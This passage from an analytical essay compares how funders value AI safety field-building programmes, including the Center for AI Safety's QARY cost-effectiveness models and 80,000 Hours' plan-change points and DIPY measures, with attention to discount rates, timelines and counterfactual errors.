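The paper starts with a deliberately simple example. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work on adversarial robustness until year 60 with the programme, and on topics irrelevant to safety without it. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. Results like this depend heavily on long careers. If research stopped counting in five years, each student would have three years of research instead of 58, and the programme would add only 3 QARYs per $1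 million.

The full models add costs, career prospects, ability, relevance, productivity and a 20% research discount rate, with these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
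| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Comparison: one scientist funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: one doctoral student funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

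The Center warned against taking these numbers out of context. Most of the inputs are first guesses, which it adjusted to be consistent with one another and with the beliefs of its staff and outside practitioners. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers, and to compensate, it leaned towards optimism where it was unsure.

A student programme's estimated value depends most on how relevant its research topic is. The Center found that switching between two plausible views of how relevant different topics are could change the result by a factor of a thousand. It also tried large changes to wages, fixed costs, job prospects and the value of different roles, and only one of these changed any student programme's result by more than a factor of about three. The Center estimates that the Trojan Detection Challenge produces 390 QARYs per $1 million. A hypothetical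 prize modelled on it, with $15,000 less in awards and a topic the Center considers ten times as relevant, produces 9,900.

Relevance matters much less when comparing an earlier start with an additional researcher. If Ruth and Daniel would work on the same topic, relevance multiplies both their totals by the same factor and cancels out. The same is true of role and ability. Ruth is an engineer, so the Center's weights might reduce her two years to a fifth of a QARY, but they would reduce Daniel's six years in the same proportion. A funder does need these weights to compare the fellowship with something quite different. If each weighted year counts as one QARY, the invented fellowship produces 8.6 QARYs for $500,000, or 17 per $1 million, which is worse than everything in the table except Atlas. If all the recruits worked on trojans, the figure would be about 170, the same as for funding a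 scientist directly.

### How the QARY models treat time

The QARY formula can value an earlier start. Without the programme, Ruth's relevance would be zero for two years and then the same as with it, so the difference would be those two years. In practice, though, the Center described each group by an average. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, it assumed that 2% of participants' later research moves to trojans, and said this could mean that everyone shifts slightly or a few people shift completely. It could also mean that some people move to the topic a little sooner than they otherwise would. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, so nobody can use it to work out how the result would change if transformative AI were three years away.

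The models show how the discount rate affects the choice between students and professionals. Before adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount rate, the undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge scored 5,500. After these adjustments, the stipends scored 340 and the challenge 390. The stipends' score fell by a factor of about 50, compared with about 14 for the professional programmes, because students do most of their research years after the programme. The final scores are so close that a discount rate somewhat below 20% would make the stipends score higher again. The NeurIPS workshop and social event scored far above every student programme both before and after the adjustments.

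The professional programmes rank in the same order at every discount rate, since they all affect research that starts immediately. The student programmes also keep much the same order, except for the university group, which comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. It does well at high rates because some of its members are already doctoral students and will produce research soon. According to the paper, a high rate may correspond to very short timelines, in which case programmes with older students are a better choice.

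That agrees with the worked example, but the QARY models cover sixty years and have no separate horizon. To use them with a forecast, an evaluator has to cut off the later years or give them less weight, without counting timelines twice.

### Objections to the baselines

Readers were puzzled by the two comparison rows. One asked how funding a scientist for a year could produce more than 80 quality-adjusted years, or how funding a doctoral student for five years could produce more than 8. He expected much less, and wondered whether the models included people the scientist would go on to influence.

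The models assume that the funder picks a scientist ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher, and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. One year of that work is therefore worth 100 QARYs. Discounting within the year and a small allowance for productivity reduce this to 84. The author's rough calculation for the doctoral student also starts from 100, then multiplies by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for being a student, five years of work and about 0.5 for discounting, which gives 12.5. More exact inputs bring the result close to the published figure.

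The explanation shows how the numbers were calculated but not whether they are right. Participants in the student programmes have roughly average ability in the models, between 0.9 and 1.5 times the norm, so assuming tenfold ability for directly funded scientists makes direct funding look better by comparison. If the funder could only find scientists of average ability, the first baseline would fall from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17, and the student group would do eight times as well instead of slightly worse. A reader who thinks 84 is too high because of the ability figure should therefore think better of field-building. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found every ability setting at one.

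The most striking result was for the NeurIPS social event, but a reader who ran the code questioned it. He found that the code gave each attendee about half a QARY, on the assumption that attending raised the relevance of their research by about a quarter. He thought that was hard to believe of a social event, and he suspected that two parts of the code used different numbers of attendees. The Center doesn't recommend spending the whole budget on such events, since they can't grow much. The score is for one cheap event, and a second on the same scale would not necessarily do as well.

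### An estimate for AI Safety Camp

Such a figure can change quickly. In a forum discussion of AI Safety Camp, one writer estimated that the camp produces a new AI safety researcher for every $30,000 it spends, and assumed that each one does ten years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted research. That is 333 QARYs per $1 million, well above the 19 that the Center estimated for its own summer course.

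A commenter who knew the Center's models thought this far too optimistic. At a discount rate of 20%, even an endless career is worth only five years of present research, so no researcher could contribute the ten discounted years the estimate assumed. The estimate also ignored the Center's low weight for engineers. The writer then assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists, gave the others no weight, and replaced the ten years with 4.5, the discounted value of ten consecutive years. This gave 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 QARYs per $1 million. The writer added that the figure should be lower because the camp takes newcomers who need time to enter the field, and a three-year delay would halve it.

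This delay is the time between the camp and the participant's first research job, and it lowers the value of everyone the camp recruits. A longer delay in Ruth's case raises the value of recruiting her, because her delay is the time she would have lost without the programme.

Even the halved figure allows for ten years of research. If research stopped counting in five years and the new researchers took three years to start, each would have two years left, worth 0.92 of a year after discounting. The camp would then produce about 15 QARYs per $1 million.

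The estimate also leaves out the value of bringing people forward. In Arb Research's survey, twice as many people said the camp had nudged them along as called it pivotal. If each nudge saved one year, it would be worth 0.51 of a new researcher after discounting, on the same five-year horizon. Two nudges would then be worth slightly more than one new researcher, so earlier starts would account for about half of the camp's value and the figure of 15 would roughly double.

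### Points and dollars for changes of career

80,000 Hours has been trying to quantify the value of career changes for longer than any other organisation in the field. Until 2019, it counted "plan changes", recording one when someone said they had changed their career plans because of its help and expected to do more good as a result. It rated each plan change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points according to how much impact it expected its help to add. By the end of 2018, it had recorded about 2,000 changes rated 1, 133 rated 10, 20 rated 100 and one rated 1,000.

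A typical change rated 100 was someone moving into a promising position in one of its priority careers, such as research on AI strategy. According to the appendix to the same review, a change rated 10 was often someone with about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in such a position, or someone with "a less convincing counterfactual story". So the points combine the size of a change, its chance of success and the chance that it would have happened anyway. Bringing a good researcher's entry forward by a year could get the same rating as a small chance of a whole new career. On a long horizon this hardly matters, as long as the points are right on average. When timelines shorten, the small chance of a career loses most of its value and the one-year gain may lose none, but both still have 10 points. Correcting the old totals requires going back to the individual cases.

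80,000 Hours also asked donors and researchers how much money they would give to have someone start several years sooner in a job of the kind rated 100. The answers were typically between $1 million and $3 million, in donations to a fund that supports work on the long-term future. The organisation listed its own costs as $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time for every 100 points. (Its totals of about $3.2 million and 6,000 points would give nearer $53,000.)

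Comparing the $1–3 million with $45,000 suggests that the work was worth 22 to 67 times what it cost. But 80,000 Hours considers its staff's time, which could have gone to other valuable work, a larger cost than the money. If "several years" means three, and a year of staff time is worth as much as a year of work by the people they helped, the 0.45 of a year costs $150,000 to $450,000, and the work is worth only five or six times the combined cost. The organisation's own estimate is lower still. It puts the median change rated 100 at a year or more of extra work, a bit more than twice the 0.45 of a year that went in.

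Another problem with the donors' valuations is that they date from 2018, and a speed-up of several years can't be worth that much if only two years remain. 80,000 Hours also came to distrust a related survey, in which organisations put money values on their recent hires, partly because the survey took too little account of the senior staff time that new hires use up. 80,000 Hours therefore stopped publishing an estimate of the value of its own staff's time, which relied on the same survey.

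An average cost over many years may also be a poor guide to the cost of the next recruit. In 2018 the cost of each point, averaged over the organisation's history, rose by 27%. The team thought diminishing returns might be the cause, but that the rise more likely came from spending that would take years to produce results.

### Discounted, impact-adjusted peak years

80,000 Hours replaced its points with two new measures in 2019. One is the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY), which appears in its annual review (80,000 Hours, 2020). It counts years of work at a person's peak, adjusted for how much good the work does and discounted the later it happens. A DIPY is close to a QARY but covers every kind of career, including work in government, which QARYs leave out.

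Years are a much better unit than points for valuing earlier starts. Someone who starts two years sooner can add as many as two peak years to the end of their career, as the training curve shows. But if transformative AI is three years away, a newcomer may never reach their peak, so an evaluator would have to count each year of training as a fraction of a peak year.

The member of staff who used to run the organisation's impact evaluation gave a frank list of the unit's flaws in a forum discussion:

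- The results lag by years.
- Producing them takes hundreds of hours.
- They need many judgement calls, which outsiders find hard to assess, and two people rating the same case often disagree. So does the same person at different times.
- Most of the evidence comes from participants answering questions put by the organisation's own staff, so some will give the answer they think the staff want.
- The case studies can't be published.
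- The unit captures only a small fraction of the organisation's impact, and none of its side effects.

He therefore weighed the DIPY alongside surveys, data on how people used the services, and impressions of the quality of the work.

An outside researcher who had evaluated the organisation added that the adjustment for impact is probably the biggest source of uncertainty. People who doubt that advanced AI is coming, or who think recruiting people into AI safety does harm, could put the total at zero or below. The adjustment has probably become more important since then, because 80,000 Hours (2025) reports focusing more on making artificial general intelligence go well.

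The other measure, the criteria-based plan change, is quicker to collect than DIPYs. The organisation counts one when someone took a different job or course of study and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without its help. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that it had increased their impact, and 266 of them met these criteria. Staff thought 19 of the cases looked most impressive and another 69 moderately so. Because the measure depends on a yes-or-no judgement about whether someone would have made the change anyway, it can give no credit for an earlier start.

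### Checking an estimate

An evaluator can test a total by changing several inputs at once. For the invented fellowship, an unfavourable but plausible combination is a two-year horizon with six people who would have started at the same time anyway, two who would have started later and two who would never have started. The programme then adds 2.2 weighted years, or 0.6 after subtracting the organisers' research, at nearly $900,000 per net year. With a ten-year horizon and only one person who would have started at the same time, the net gain is 11 years at about $45,000 each. The cost per net year therefore varies about twentyfold, which a single published figure of $72,000 would not show.

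A wide range of estimates doesn't always prevent a decision, because the same programme may be better across the whole range. Suppose a rival programme costs the same as the fellowship and recruits three people who would never have entered the field, but brings nobody's entry forward. With the training curve and a five-year horizon, the rival adds 8.4 adjusted years and the fellowship adds 13.1. With a 20% discount rate, the fellowship adds more at any horizon. Without discounting, the rival adds more if the horizon is longer than eleven and a half years. So a funder who expects transformative AI within ten years can choose the fellowship without settling on a discount rate, but one who expects it in thirty years has to settle the rate first.

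Reversing an assumption is a harsher test. The Center for AI Safety did this by plotting its results for negative discount rates as well as positive ones. For the fellowship, changing the rate from 20% to minus 20% more than doubles the total, from 8.6 to 19.7, but earlier starts still account for 54% of it, down from 61%. Reversing the assumption about jobs matters more. If every recruit displaces someone three quarters as good, the fellowship is worth barely more than the organisers' time. An evaluator who found this would do better to spend a week asking employers about displacement than to refine the discount rate.

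The most informative check is to have someone else ask the participants again later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, did this with some of the people behind the largest plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked more detailed questions about what would have happened otherwise, and some of them described a much smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by about a factor of two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. Five changes rated 100 or more did not meet the standard the organisation then adopted.

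80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too ready to believe it had changed the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already knew others who might have helped them make the same move. It had counted some Ruths as Daniels, a mistake that affects the total less when the horizon is short. Correcting it cuts the estimated value of recruiting that person by 95% over a forty-year career, but by only 38% in the worked example, where five years are left.

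It had also made a mistake in valuing people like Ruth. When it credited itself with speeding up someone's entry into the field, it had not properly subtracted the skills and connections that the person would have gained in the meantime. For Ruth, this means subtracting what she would have gained from two years at the software firm, which might have let her skip a trainee year.

If a follow-up halved the invented fellowship's gain from 8.6 weighted years to 4.3, the organisers' lost research would still be 1.6 weighted years. The net gain would be 2.7 years, and the cost per net year would rise from $72,000 to about $187,000. Overestimating the gain distorts the cost per year most for programmes that use a lot of skilled people's time.

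Estimates for past years can later be revised up or down. In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours lowered its estimate of plan changes per staff member by 20% for 2018–2019 but raised it for 2016–2017. A single year's evaluation is therefore better treated as a forecast, to be corrected as people's careers develop.

With short timelines, a correction that takes three years may come too late to matter. Organisers can get part of the answer by comparing applicants' forecasts with what rejected applicants are doing six months later. They should also record each participant's possible start dates, the probabilities and the role separately, because a funder can then redo the sum in an afternoon when the forecasts change, which isn't possible with a total expressed in points.
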